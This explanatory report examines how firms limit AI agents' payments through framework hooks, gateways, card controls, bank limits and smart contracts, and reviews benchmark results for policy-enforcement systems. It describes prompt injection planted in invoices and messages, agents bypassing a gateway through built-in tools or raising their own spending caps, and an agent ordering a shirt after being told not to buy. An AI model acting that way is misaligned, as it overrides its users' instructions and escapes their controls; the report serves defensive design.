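A gateway is a separate service that receives the agents' tool calls and passes on the ones it allows. AWS offers one, and its policy checks became generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, AWS, 2026). Because the rules sit outside the agents' code, several agents can share them. The list of tools that the gateway gives the model also omits any that the rules would always deny.

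The gateway gets the user's identity from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, but the model itself writes the amount and the payee. A rule can therefore rely on the identity, but it can only restrict the amount and the payee.

Identity matters when several people share an agent. Kodathala points out that a policy that checks only a tool call's arguments can't distinguish the owner from a stranger who writes in the same chat, so it has to permit a tool for both or forbid it for both. Kodathala's gateway requires a fresh signature on each user's message. This doesn't help against text planted in an invoice that the manager asked the agent to pay, because the manager's signature is genuine, so the only remaining protection is the limits on amount and payee.

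The gateway is getting better at checking totals. AWS's Cedar rules evaluate one request at a time, but InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS has introduced a second language, Dogwood, for rules about sequences and running totals. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules use the history of a single session. If the agent paid the supplier 5,000 dollars in a morning session and handles the euro invoice in a new session that afternoon, the total starts again at zero, so the firm still needs its own ledger to enforce the daily limit.

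A gateway also governs only the calls that go through it. Kodathala connected two agent programs to a gateway and left their built-in tools for commands, files and the web switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala describes three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

1. A program inspects the agent's settings and reports any built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's.
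2. The firm puts the agent on a network whose only way out is the gateway.
3. The gateway keeps the passwords and keys, and adds them to a call only after allowing it.

The third remedy suits payments best, because a script that bypasses the gateway may still reach the bank but has no credential to pay with.

The check can also run on the server that provides the tool, where it applies to every program that calls the tool. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for such servers, has agents submit changes as drafts first. It also includes an optional safeguard in case the facts change between the check and the action. A firm can add a server-side check to payment software it runs itself, but not to its bank's software.

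### A card with its own limits

The means of payment can have its own limits. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes single-task virtual cards that stop working after one use. Stripe checks the limits when a shop tries to charge the card, so they apply whether the agent pays through a tool, a script or a browser.

According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first confirms that there is enough money, the card is active and its limits allow the purchase. It can then ask the business that issued the card to approve or decline it. The business can apply its own policy by comparing the shop with details stored alongside the card, such as the invoice the card was meant to pay.

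The card's limits can't restrict which items the agent buys, so an agent whose card is restricted to office suppliers can still buy a games console from a supplier that sells them. The firm has to trust the card issuer and anyone who can change the card's settings.

Card spending totals can also lag. Stripe applies a default limit of 500 dollars a day to a new card with no limits of its own, but it adds up spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds. An agent that made ten purchases of 400 dollars within half a minute could spend 4,000 dollars before the total was updated. Stripe's fixed limit of 10,000 dollars per authorisation wouldn't stop any of these purchases.

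A limit on one card also doesn't cap spending on the cardholder's other cards. Solaris' *Card spending controls*, the guide to a bank's card service, describes limits on a single card or on all of a cardholder's cards together. None of these limits would apply to the euro invoice if the supplier accepts only bank transfers.

### The bank or card network

The bank sees every payment from the account, including those from other agents and those a clerk sends by hand. It knows the payee's account number and the amount. It doesn't see the firm's accounts at other banks, and it normally has no access to the invoice, the delivery record or the manager's approval. A card network, which carries requests between the shop's bank and the card's issuer, similarly sees shops and amounts.

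A firm that relies on a bank's daily limit needs to know how the bank counts payments toward it. BVNK, a payment provider, reduces the day's allowance as soon as it processes a payment, so two simultaneous payments can't both use the same part of it. But BVNK starts counting only when a firm first creates the limit. If the manager created a limit of 10,000 dollars at noon, the morning's 5,000 wouldn't count, and the euro invoice would pass at 5,306.40 dollars. The morning's payment would count if the manager were changing an existing limit. A payment that waits several days for approval counts toward the limit for the day it was created.

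### A smart contract

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold crypto tokens and set the conditions for moving them. The contract checks these conditions for every transfer from it, whichever software requested the transfer. Biconomy supplies such contracts for agents and offers rules that limit which functions an agent can use, with what values, when and how many times.

The contract can check amounts and addresses and keep its own totals, but it can't determine why the agent is paying, whether an address belongs to the supplier, or what the firm has paid through its bank. Chainlink's *VolumeRatePolicy*, a contract that limits how much can move in a set period, tracks each account separately, so an agent that controls two accounts can move twice the limit.

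| Place | What the check can see | What it cannot see | Whom the firm must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework hook | Amount, payee and often the purpose | Other agents' payments without a shared ledger, and what happens inside a script | The framework and the computer it runs on |
| Gateway | The verified user, amount and payee, plus totals across agents if it reads a shared ledger | Calls that go around it, and any purpose that the call doesn't state | Whoever runs the gateway and edits its rules |
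| Card | Shop, amount, and totals for the card or cardholder | The items, and payments by other methods | The card issuer and whoever controls the settings |
| Bank or card network | Payee and amount, and at the bank every payment from the account | Purpose, consent, and accounts elsewhere | The bank or network, and whoever can change the limits |
| Smart contract | Function, address, amount and its own totals | Purpose, the owner of an address, and payments outside the blockchain | The contract's code and its owner |

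### Why one limit isn't enough

The checks with the most information about a payment's purpose are the easiest for the agent to bypass. The bank can stop any payment from the account, but it can't recognise a wrong invoice. A firm therefore needs narrow rules close to the agent and broader ones at the bank.

A payment has to satisfy every limit on its route, so the lowest one decides. The agent may have several routes, and the firm is exposed to the worst of them:

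largest possible payment = the highest, over all routes, of the lowest limit on that route

Suppose the gateway allows 6,000 dollars per payment, the bank allows 40,000, and the account holds 300,000. If the agent can bypass the gateway and reach the bank with a script, only the bank's limit applies and it can send 40,000 at once. Lowering the gateway's cap to 3,000 wouldn't change that. Without the bank's limit, the agent could send the whole 300,000.

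The bank's limit can't match the gateway's, because the firm must pay the 30,000-dollar insurance premium from the same account. The firm can stop the script from bypassing the gateway by keeping the bank password there, or it can give the agent a separate account with a small balance.

Layers can also catch each other's mistakes. If the gateway and the bank each miss one bad payment in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss one in 10,000. The actual rate is higher because some failures affect both layers. For example, if a single administrator's password can change both limits, someone who steals it can defeat both, so it is better to have different people control each limit.

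*Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes an AWS preview service that lets agents pay for online tools and data. The service separates the layers. The gateway controls which paid tools an agent can call and with what arguments, and a payment session limits how much the agent can spend and for how long.

### Who may change the limits

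An amount cap doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it. The agent could set the limit to 50,000 dollars with one tool call and pay 48,000 with the next, and the payment would comply with the new limit. Changing the policy is itself a mutating action, and it needs a stricter check than a payment does because it affects every later payment.

In AWS's payment service, no role can both set a budget and spend from it. If the agent has only the role that makes payments, a planted instruction could make it waste the existing budget but not increase it.

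Requiring several people to approve a change gives similar protection. Ripple's guide to crypto wallet policies describes a setup in which a new policy takes effect only after, for example, two of three approvers agree. If the firm hasn't set up a group of approvers, anyone holding a software credential with the right permission can activate a policy at once, so an agent with that credential could too.

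Consumer controls raise the same problem. Cross River's *Velocity controls*, a bank's guide to card limits, describes spending limits that cardholders can set for themselves. An agent logged in as the cardholder could presumably change those limits. A limit set by the card's issuer is safer if the cardholder's login can't change it.

Even a small edit can undo a limit. In Chainlink's contract, changing the length of the period resets every account's total to zero. If the owner shortened the period from 24 hours to 23 partway through, every account could immediately move the full amount again.

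Other edits seem to tighten a rule but actually loosen it. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition to this exception, so it now covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, which the old rule denied. AWS has a tool that compares the two versions mathematically and marks the new one as more permissive. A firm could require a second person's approval for any change that the tool marks this way.

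The agent can also weaken a policy without changing its rules if it can edit the supplier list or the ledger, or issue itself another card. The ban on changing the policy has to cover these actions too.

### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke published in March 2026, combines a hook in the agent framework with a decision service that can run elsewhere. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do. The sample passport lets a research agent fetch web pages, read files and make payments, with limits of $5,000 per transaction, $25,000 a day and 60 calls a minute.

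A registry issues and signs each passport, and the software verifies the signature on every tool call. An agent that altered the 5,000 to 50,000 would make the signature invalid. The rules themselves are in separate files, called policy packs, for tasks such as refunds or file access. When the agent proposes a tool call, the decision service takes these steps:

1. It denies the call if the passport isn't active.
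2. It denies the call if the passport doesn't list the required capability, such as making payments.
3. It looks up the policy pack for that capability, and denies the call if there is none.
4. It denies the call if the agent's owner hasn't passed the level of identity checks that the pack requires.
5. It compares the call with the passport's limits, one rule at a time, and denies it at the first violation.
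6. It refers the call to a person if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise it allows the call.

Each decision goes into a signed log with its reason. The euro invoice, at 5,306.40 dollars, would fail at step 5 if its pack contained the sample rule on transaction size. A payment above the cap therefore never reaches a person, because referral comes later, at step 6. The approval setting is set per passport, not per amount, so switching it on would refer every payment that passes the rules to a person. Uchibeke specified referral but had not built it, so firms that need it have to add it in their own software.

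The daily limit is harder to reconcile with the design. Uchibeke states that the decision is deterministic and that the rules use no external state. An agent might propose six identical payments of 5,000 dollars in one day. If the tool call, the passport and the rules are the same each time, the sixth payment must get the same decision as the first, even though it brings the total to 30,000 dollars. The sample rules test only the per-transaction limit.

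The check can enforce the 25,000-dollar limit only if at least one of its inputs changes after each payment. The framework could attach the day's total to each tool call, as in the workaround described earlier, but it would then need a locked ledger of its own. If the rules read that ledger directly, the claim about external state would no longer be true. Uchibeke acknowledges that version 1.0 evaluates each call separately and leaves running totals to a draft of version 1.1.

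On the company's servers, the median decision took 53 milliseconds across 1,000 requests in each configuration, and 99% took less than 77. These figures exclude the time a request spends travelling to the servers and back. The check was slower on the user's own computer, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it had to start a separate Python program, but both delays are short compared with the time a bank transfer takes.

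Uchibeke makes three assumptions about trust: the framework always calls the hook, the decision software works as specified, and nobody has stolen the signing keys. The first matters most for whether an agent can skip the check. Uchibeke acknowledges that the claim that agents can't bypass the check is conditional on the framework, and that someone who controls the framework can avoid the hook entirely. The signature on the passport doesn't help then, because the hook that would read it never runs.

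### What the test measured

Uchibeke tested the design with a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into sending them money. No real money was involved. The contest had five tiers, and the paper compares the easiest with the hardest.

| | Permissive tier | Restrictive tier |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any payee, high limits | No permission to pay, limit of 0 dollars |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
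| Successful transfers | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

In the permissive tier, the model declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts. The policy received the other 586 and denied five. In total, 588 attempts succeeded, including seven from a trial period before the check was fully connected. People could often manipulate the model, and a policy with loose limits did almost nothing to stop them.

The zero in the restrictive tier is much weaker evidence than it appears, because a policy that permits no payments will always produce that result if the hook works. The same policy would also have refused the euro invoice. One passage in the paper describes this tier as allowing transfers to approved payees within limits, which contradicts the description of the test.

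The two groups of participants may also have differed, because people chose their own tier and the hardest one, with its $5,000 prize, attracted more persistent attackers. Uchibeke also founded APort, which develops the system and uses the 0% figure in its promotion.

A September follow-up, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), provides a better comparison by replaying 4,371 messages from the contest to 14 newer models, with and without the check. The paper calls the restrictive tier's zero "structural rather than empirical". At the three middle tiers, the policy permits some payees and forbids others. Without the check, money went to a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 replays (0.18%). With the check, this happened in none of the 69,297 replays, 25,370 of which included a permitted payment.

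The check therefore stopped the wrong transfers without stopping all payments. But the improvement was from 0.18% to zero, far smaller than one would expect from the contest's 74.6%. The 140 transfers also came from only 24 of the 790 original sessions at those tiers, with 67 from a single session. Allowing for this, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the failure rate with the check at 0.38% per session.

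In the replays, the agent had only one tool that could move money, and the check covered it. The replays tested whether the policy made the right decision, but not whether an agent with a command line and a stored bank password would have found another way to pay.

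## How well do such policies work, and what do they cost?

Most developers of pre-execution policies test them on two public benchmarks. Both run an agent through simulated tasks and check the results automatically.

τ²-bench, introduced earlier, tests customer service under a written policy. A language model plays the customer, and the agent handles airline bookings, retail orders or phone problems. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent met any other conditions of the task. Some tasks call for a change and others for a refusal. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones in which the agent has to prevent a forbidden change.

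AgentDojo tests prompt injection by pairing an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal and planting the attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. The tasks cover banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo has no written policy, so developers who need one write their own.

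### Faults in rules drafted by a language model

Yu and colleagues report the most detailed results. Their software, NOMOS, generates rules once per policy and then applies them without a model. For each sentence of the policy, a small open-weight Gemma model picks a condition from a prepared list, such as "the user has not confirmed", and names the tools the condition applies to. NOMOS repeats this five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produced.

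The software repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline drafts (37%) and 7 of 53 retail drafts (13%) because they had structural faults that would have kept them from working.

| Fault | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | The agent must identify the customer first, but the rule also blocks the lookups that identify customers | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a lookup | Checking a flight's status needs the customer's "yes" | 5 | 0 |
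| The rule reads a detail the tool call doesn't contain | A condition about insurance applies to changes of flight | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can satisfy the rule | The rule requires a login, but the airline tools don't include one | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool | A condition on compensation applies to all calls | 11 | 2 |

After the software merged duplicates and dropped drafts without a majority, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate run without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. One of the retail rules would have stopped every conversation at the step where the agent identifies the customer.

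A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules applied to all 14 tools and required a login that didn't exist, so it would have blocked every call.

The checks cover one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that block each other. They also can't detect when a rule misstates the policy. One telecom policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate.

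Yu and colleagues caught this mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A firm can test a new rule the same way against last month's ledger. If the rule would have refused nearly all the correct payments, it is wrong.

Faults that let calls through are harder to notice, because nobody complains. One rule was meant to block emails to unknown recipients, but it checked an argument named `recipient` when the tool's argument was named `recipients`, so it never found a recipient and never refused a call. In the Slack tasks, rules with similar mismatches let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. After the software compared the names and corrected the rules, none succeeded. A cap that reads `amount` could fail in the same way on a tool that uses `value`, unless the policy denies calls with missing fields.

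### Results on airline and retail tasks

Yu and colleagues then ran a Gemma agent with and without the rules. They counted violations using a separate, hand-written set of rules, so that the rules being tested weren't also used to measure the results.

| | Changes the agent made | Changes that broke the policy | Share if one "yes" covers a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, without the rules | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 36.8% |
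| Airline, with the rules | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 2.6% |
| Retail, without the rules | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 13.6% |
| Retail, with the rules | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 5.3% |

The last column matters because the policy requires the customer's "yes" before any action that updates the database, but a single "yes" to several changes could cover all of them or only the first. The same ambiguity arises with the manager who approves 40 invoices with one click.

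Yu and colleagues prefer separate confirmations, for the security reasons given earlier. Without the rules, this requirement accounts for nearly half of the airline violations and more than half of the retail ones. If separate confirmations aren't required, the rules still reduce the violation rate, but 14-fold instead of 26-fold for airline tasks and 2.6-fold instead of 4.5-fold for retail.

In the airline tasks, the agent also made only a third as many changes with the rules, because they refused 226 attempted changes. It still completed 47.6% of its task attempts, compared with 39.2% without the rules, although that difference could be chance. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 20% to 32%, which could also be chance, but the gains for two, three and four attempts in a row were statistically significant. In the retail tasks, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%,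 a difference well within chance.

Part of the airline gain probably comes from tasks where the right answer is to change nothing. This is clearest with a second agent model, Llama-3.3-70B. Under the same rules, its violations fell from 359 of 413 changes to 2 of 28, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 attempts). Since the agent made only 28 changes, at least 89 successful attempts changed nothing. The rules are evidently good at stopping forbidden changes, but this result is little evidence of whether they help an agent carry out permitted ones.

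The measured violation rate also depends on which parts of the policy the hand-written rules cover. Yu and colleagues had another language model review a sample of 160 changes. It found a refund to a card that was neither the customer's original payment method nor a gift card, and exchanges of an item for itself. The hand-written rules had missed both kinds of violation. When Yu and colleagues added rules against them to the hand-written set, the retail violation rate with the compiled rules rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiled rules had missed them too.

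According to the records, the reviewing model was wrong in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules. For example, it classified four bookings as too old for the 24-hour cancellation window when customers had made them 23 hours earlier, a subtraction that a fixed rule would have got right every time.

### Planted instructions in banking tasks

For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy, which their software turned into three rules:

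- The agent may pay only people whom the user named or who appear in the account's transaction history.
- A new password must come from the user.
- The user must have asked for a change.

The researchers paired each of 16 ordinary tasks with each of 9 attacker's goals and ran every pair twice. The attacker succeeded in 134 of 288 runs (46.5%) without the rules and in none with them. The agent still proposed the attacker's action in 122 of the runs with the rules, but the rules blocked it each time, so this result doesn't depend on the agent's own caution. A further attack added claims that the user had approved the change or that the payee was already known, and it failed in all 144 runs.

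But the zero counts only the attacker's goals that were achieved. In 8 of the 288 runs, planted instructions led the agent to send money to a known but wrong payee. The agent was told to pay the attacker and to mention in the payment the account number of a friend who had shared a pizza with the user. It usually paid the friend instead. The payee rule allowed this payment because the friend was in the transaction history. The rule about the user's request didn't help, because its software treated any payment to a known payee as requested.

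The eight runs sent out 710 dollars in total, about 89 dollars each, too little for any sensible amount cap to stop. The Llama agent did more damage, sending known payees a total of 41,250 dollars in 11 of 140 runs. That included four payments of 10,000 dollars in a task where the user had only asked a question. The 6,000-dollar cap from the invoice example would have blocked all four. Stopping the small payments too would require a rule that matches each payment to a request for it, which Yu and colleagues propose but haven't tested.

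### False refusals

Without an attack, the Gemma agent completed 38 of 48 banking runs without the rules (79.2%) and 34 with them (70.8%). That difference could be chance, because the runs covered only 16 different tasks. The rules refused three payments in those runs. Two were for the legitimate bill described earlier, whose account number appeared only in the bill. The rules correctly refused the third, a refund that the agent had mistakenly addressed to the user's own account. The rest of the drop came from runs in which the rules refused nothing.

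Two false refusals in 48 runs is a modest cost. The same approach was much more expensive elsewhere.

| AgentDojo tasks | Attack success, without and with the rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% and 3.6% | 75.0% and 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% and 0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% and 0% | 87.5% and 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% and 0% | 90.5% and 14.3% |

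Most of the spread comes from where the agent learns whom to pay or contact. Banking users mostly name the payee or refer to someone they have paid before. Slack users often ask the agent to open a link or message a channel that it has to find by reading other messages. The attacks also rely on the agent acting on what it reads in messages, so a rule that allows only what the user named can't distinguish these requests from attacks.

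The airline policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but it does let those customers change cabin. The compiled rule refused both. The main comparison couldn't reveal this error because the hand-written rules contained it too, so they matched all 228 refusals in that comparison. The researchers found it only when they checked a sample of refusals against the policy itself.

### Other ways to write and apply the rules

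In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a new policy for each task. The policy lists the tool calls the task needs, and the software blocks all others. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy. A solver, a program that proves logical statements, checks whether a change would allow anything the current policy blocks. If it would, the change needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

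This approach works less well when the user's request doesn't identify the payee. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on their banking tasks, where it cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Nine of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from a request to pay a bill "like last month". A policy written from that request can't specify the right account, so the attacker's account also passes.

*Sapien* also has a model write a policy for each task, but the policy can depend on earlier tool results. If a user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions and can then refund only a sender and an amount from that list. The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and the tools' documentation but none of the material the agent reads, so text planted in that material doesn't reach the model.

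The Sapien test checks whether a policy leaves any route to the attacker's goal when the attacker controls the agent completely. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. The remaining 5–7% on AgentDojo isn't comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which comes from an ordinary test, where the agent ignores some attacks by itself.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which they first called PCAS. FORGE keeps a record of everything that may have influenced an action. In one example, a rule blocks an outgoing email if the agent has previously read both an untrusted document and a confidential file:

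Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

An action is "tainted" if it depends on untrusted input or on something else that is tainted, so the label persists through any number of steps. A firm could write a similar rule requiring approval for every payment influenced by an incoming email. People can write the rules in Datalog, a logic language, or a model can translate them from English. On AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control, an established method of tracking data, and completed substantially more tasks. Yu and colleagues also report that FORGE raised successful runs from 52 to 88 of 90 on τ²-bench, though they tested only six selected tasks.

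Kang and colleagues also use a model during the conversation. Their PolicyGuide software turns the policy into a graph of steps, and a second model checks which step comes next before the agent answers each customer message. With GPT 5.4 as both the agent and the second model, the share of airline tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 46.0% to 62.0%. In telecom, it rose from 19.3% to 61.4%. The same researchers' older system, which checks only mutating calls, reached 20.2% in telecom. This fits the earlier finding that telecom policies mostly concern the order of steps. The retail gain, from 59.6% to 61.4%, wasn't statistically significant.

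In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and example attacks, a solver checks them for gaps, and people review the result. When the agent proposes an action, a model fills in a fixed list of facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and fixed rules determine the decision from those facts. A correct rule can still produce the wrong decision if the model gets a fact wrong.

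With the rules in place, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against any of the four agent models tested, but the agents completed 4 to 14 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. The AgentDojo rules also worked badly on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. There, an agent completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks without any rules, 60.0% with rules developed for AgentDyn and 10.0% with rules developed for AgentDojo. A firm whose agent starts making a new kind of payment should therefore expect many false refusals until it updates the rules.

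| System | Who writes the rules | Does a model run while the agent works? | Main result | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues | A model, once per policy, with automatic checks | No | Banking attacks fell from 46.5% to 0% | From 5 to 76 points lower, depending on the tasks |
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | A model, for each task | Yes, to update the policy, but fixed rules decide | AgentDojo attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change in its developers' tests, but 17 points lower in the banking re-run |
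| *Sapien* | A model, for each task | Only for optional judgements and parts of the policy left open | Ruled out 93–95% of AgentDojo attacks | Within a few per cent |
| FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues | People, or a model that translates their policy | Only if the rules call one | 88 of 90 successful runs, up from 52 | More tasks completed than with information-flow control |
| PolicyGuide, by Kang and colleagues | A model, once per policy, checked by people | Yes, at each customer message | Telecom tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4% | Higher or about the same |
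| ActGov, by Zhang and colleagues | A model, with a solver and human review | Yes, to extract facts | No successful attacks on AgentDojo | From 4 to 14 points lower |

The last column is only a rough guide to false refusals. As the banking runs show, an agent can fail a task without any refusal, or recover from a refusal and finish the task.

### Time and money

Fixed rules take almost no time to run. Yu and colleagues' rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt a system in which a language model reads the conversation before every tool call that changes data. It made 347 model calls in 250 conversations and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. Task completion did not differ significantly between the two approaches.

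PolicyGuide costs about 40 cents per conversation. A firm that made 2,000 payments a day, with one conversation per payment, would spend 800 dollars a day. This expense may be worthwhile for phone support, where skipped steps cause most of the problems, but it is hard to justify for supplier invoices, which fixed rules can check.

Drafting the airline rules cost $1.02 with a commercial model and nothing beyond the firm's own computers with the small model. A firm that needs only a few rules may not need a model. The agent completed 42.8% of airline attempts under hand-written rules and 47.6% under compiled ones. The automatic checks are useful for both kinds of rule, because a person can also write a rule that blocks a lookup that the rule itself depends on.

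### How reliable the results are

These results come from preprints, and in each case the developers tested their own system. Yu and colleagues work for a company that hasn't released its software, so nobody outside the company can rerun the system. They did publish every rule and much of the data, which lets others look for mistakes like the one about cabin changes. They also wrote the banking policy and revised it once after a confirmation requirement made ordinary tasks fail, so the 70.8% isn't an independent measurement.

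Developers of competing systems have rerun some of these systems. Their tests are useful evidence, although each group had a reason to hope that its own system would do better. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that Progent stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks, but they also found that agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with it. The drop ranged from 6 percentage points for DeepSeek-v4-pro to 35 for MiniMax-M2.5. When a model writes the policy for each task, the results may therefore depend heavily on which model writes it.

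The agents in these tests were also weaker than the best available in October 2026, which affects both their scores and the value of the rules. Without any defence, only 3.1% to 6.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the four models in Zhang and colleagues' tests. As agents resist more attacks on their own, the rules have fewer left to stop but may cause just as many false refusals.

For DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov cut the attack success rate from 6.1% to zero but also reduced the success rate on ordinary tasks from 87.8% to 75.5%. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack and a person can finish each failed task for 15 dollars. The extra failures cost about 1.84 dollars per task. Stopping the attacks saves 0.001 × 0.061 × *L* per task, where *L* is the loss from a successful attack, so the rules save money only if *L* exceeds about 30,000 dollars. A firm with a 6,000-dollar cap and a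 10,000-dollar daily limit couldn't easily lose that much to one payee in a day. The rules might still be worthwhile if attacks were more common or if they also caught the agent's own mistakes.

### Which rules the tests covered

Most of this evidence concerns payees and confirmations. The rules that Yu and colleagues printed for airline, retail and banking tasks contain no limits on amounts of money or exchange rates, and no running total. The rules closest to a per-action cap limit each booking to five passengers and restrict how many gift cards and other payment methods a customer can use. Confirmations in these tests don't expire, and the closest rule to a time limit on consent is the 24-hour window for cancelling a booking.

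The refusals follow the same pattern. The confirmation rule accounted for 61% of refusals in the airline tasks and 84% in the retail tasks. In the banking tasks, the agent proposed the attacker's action in 183 runs, including those with the false claims of approval. The payee rule stopped it in 128 of them, the password rule in 35 and the rule about the user's request in 20. One attacker's goal was to split 30,000 dollars into three transfers. The payee rule refused the first transfer because the payee was unknown, so the running total did not affect the outcome.

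The results of replaying Uchibeke's contest also depended on whether the policy permitted the payee. Sapien's refund example checks a payment against an amount in the transaction history, not against a size limit.

The tests also provide little evidence about referring payments to people. Yu and colleagues' rules can only allow or block a call. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer who says "yes". *Sapien* leaves human approval of high-stakes actions to a separate policy.

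The lack of tests for amount limits is less worrying than it sounds. A developer can check in minutes that a rule refuses 6,001 dollars and allows 6,000. No benchmark can measure how many of a firm's own correct payments a limit would stop, because that depends on what the firm buys and from whom. The firm can count them in its past payments, as in the earlier example of choosing a cap. Yu and colleagues point out that a replayed record continues after a refusal as if nothing had happened, while a live agent would try something else. A replay can therefore count the refusals but not the payments that the agent would have corrected and sent later.

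## What can still go wrong when every check passes, and who bears the loss?

The euro invoice can eventually pass every rule, once the agent finds a quote of 1.1055 and the manager approves the payment again and accepts the higher daily total. If the supplier then never delivers the goods, the firm loses 5,306.40 dollars. All four rules worked as intended, but none required the goods to arrive before payment.

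### Money spent on the wrong thing

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent's login token is still valid, and the instruction not to buy never reaches the shop.

"Do not buy" is easy to turn into a rule. The agent's provider could convert each request into a permission for that task, and the shop would check the permission before taking the order. However, if a user changed their mind and decided to buy, the shop would also refuse that order until the agent obtained a new permission.

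A firm can enforce a purpose such as "office supplies" with a list of permitted product categories. Suppose 20 of the agent's 400 purchases in a year fall outside the list, of which four are mistakes and 16 are things the office needed, such as a fan in a heatwave. Denying all 20 would block four needed purchases for every mistake caught. Referring them to a person at 15 dollars per review would cost 300 dollars, so the rule is worthwhile if the mistakes would have cost more than 75 dollars each. The rule would not stop money from being diverted to a payee the firm already knows, as happened in the banking tests.

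### Goods that never arrive

The firm could have avoided the loss on the euro invoice by paying only after the warehouse recorded the delivery. But many correct payments fall due before delivery, including deposits, insurance premiums and software subscriptions. If 150 of the 1,000 correct payments in the earlier example were like this, the rule would stop 15% of correct payments, five times as many as the 6,000-dollar cap. The firm could exempt suppliers it knows well, but it shouldn't exempt new ones, because a fraudulent supplier will also ask for payment in advance.

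A delivery record may also show only that a box arrived, not what was in it. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, specifies whether the delivered product matches the one offered. Online shoppers usually pay before delivery, so they have to rely on returns and payment disputes.

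### Small purchases that add up to a commitment

According to the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, ten permitted purchases can together make a firm dependent on one supplier, expose its data to several services or create overlapping contracts. Suppose an agent subscribes to ten software tools at 90 dollars a month, each with a one-year minimum term. Each monthly charge is under the policy's cap of 6,000 dollars, so the policy allows every subscription, but the firm now owes 10,800 dollars over the year. If a tool starts with a free trial that turns into a paid contract, the firm pays nothing on the day the agent accepts, so a policy that covers only payments never runs.

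The firm can catch much of this by treating the acceptance of a contract as a mutating action and counting its full cost:

committed amount = monthly price × minimum term in months + any fee for leaving

The policy then needs a running total of these commitments across all suppliers. It should also refer automatic renewals and exclusivity clauses to a person, which will delay many ordinary subscriptions because automatic renewal is common.

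Dependence on a supplier is harder to measure. A firm might refer to a person any purchase that brings one supplier's share of a product category above 40%. The first purchase in a new category always brings that share to 100%, so the rule also needs a minimum amount. Even then, it would flag purchases by a firm that sensibly buys all its paper from one shop. Thoughtworks suggests choosing the control by how reversible, valuable and uncertain an action is, which would let the paper purchases through but refer a three-year contract to a person.

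### A holiday for under 3,000 dollars

PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under 3,000 dollars. The agent can accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges without asking again. Suppose a family makes this request and the agent pays 1,380 dollars for flights, 1,240 for a hotel and 160 for insurance. The total of 2,780 dollars is within the budget.

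| The agent's choice | A rule that would catch it | What else the rule would stop |
|---|---|---|
| A non-refundable fare | Ask before buying anything non-refundable | Cheap fares that the family would happily have taken |
| Insurance nobody asked for | Buy only what the user named | Checked bags, airport transfers and local taxes |
| Three separate charges | Book nothing until every part of the trip is available within the budget | Flights that sell out or become more expensive while the agent waits |

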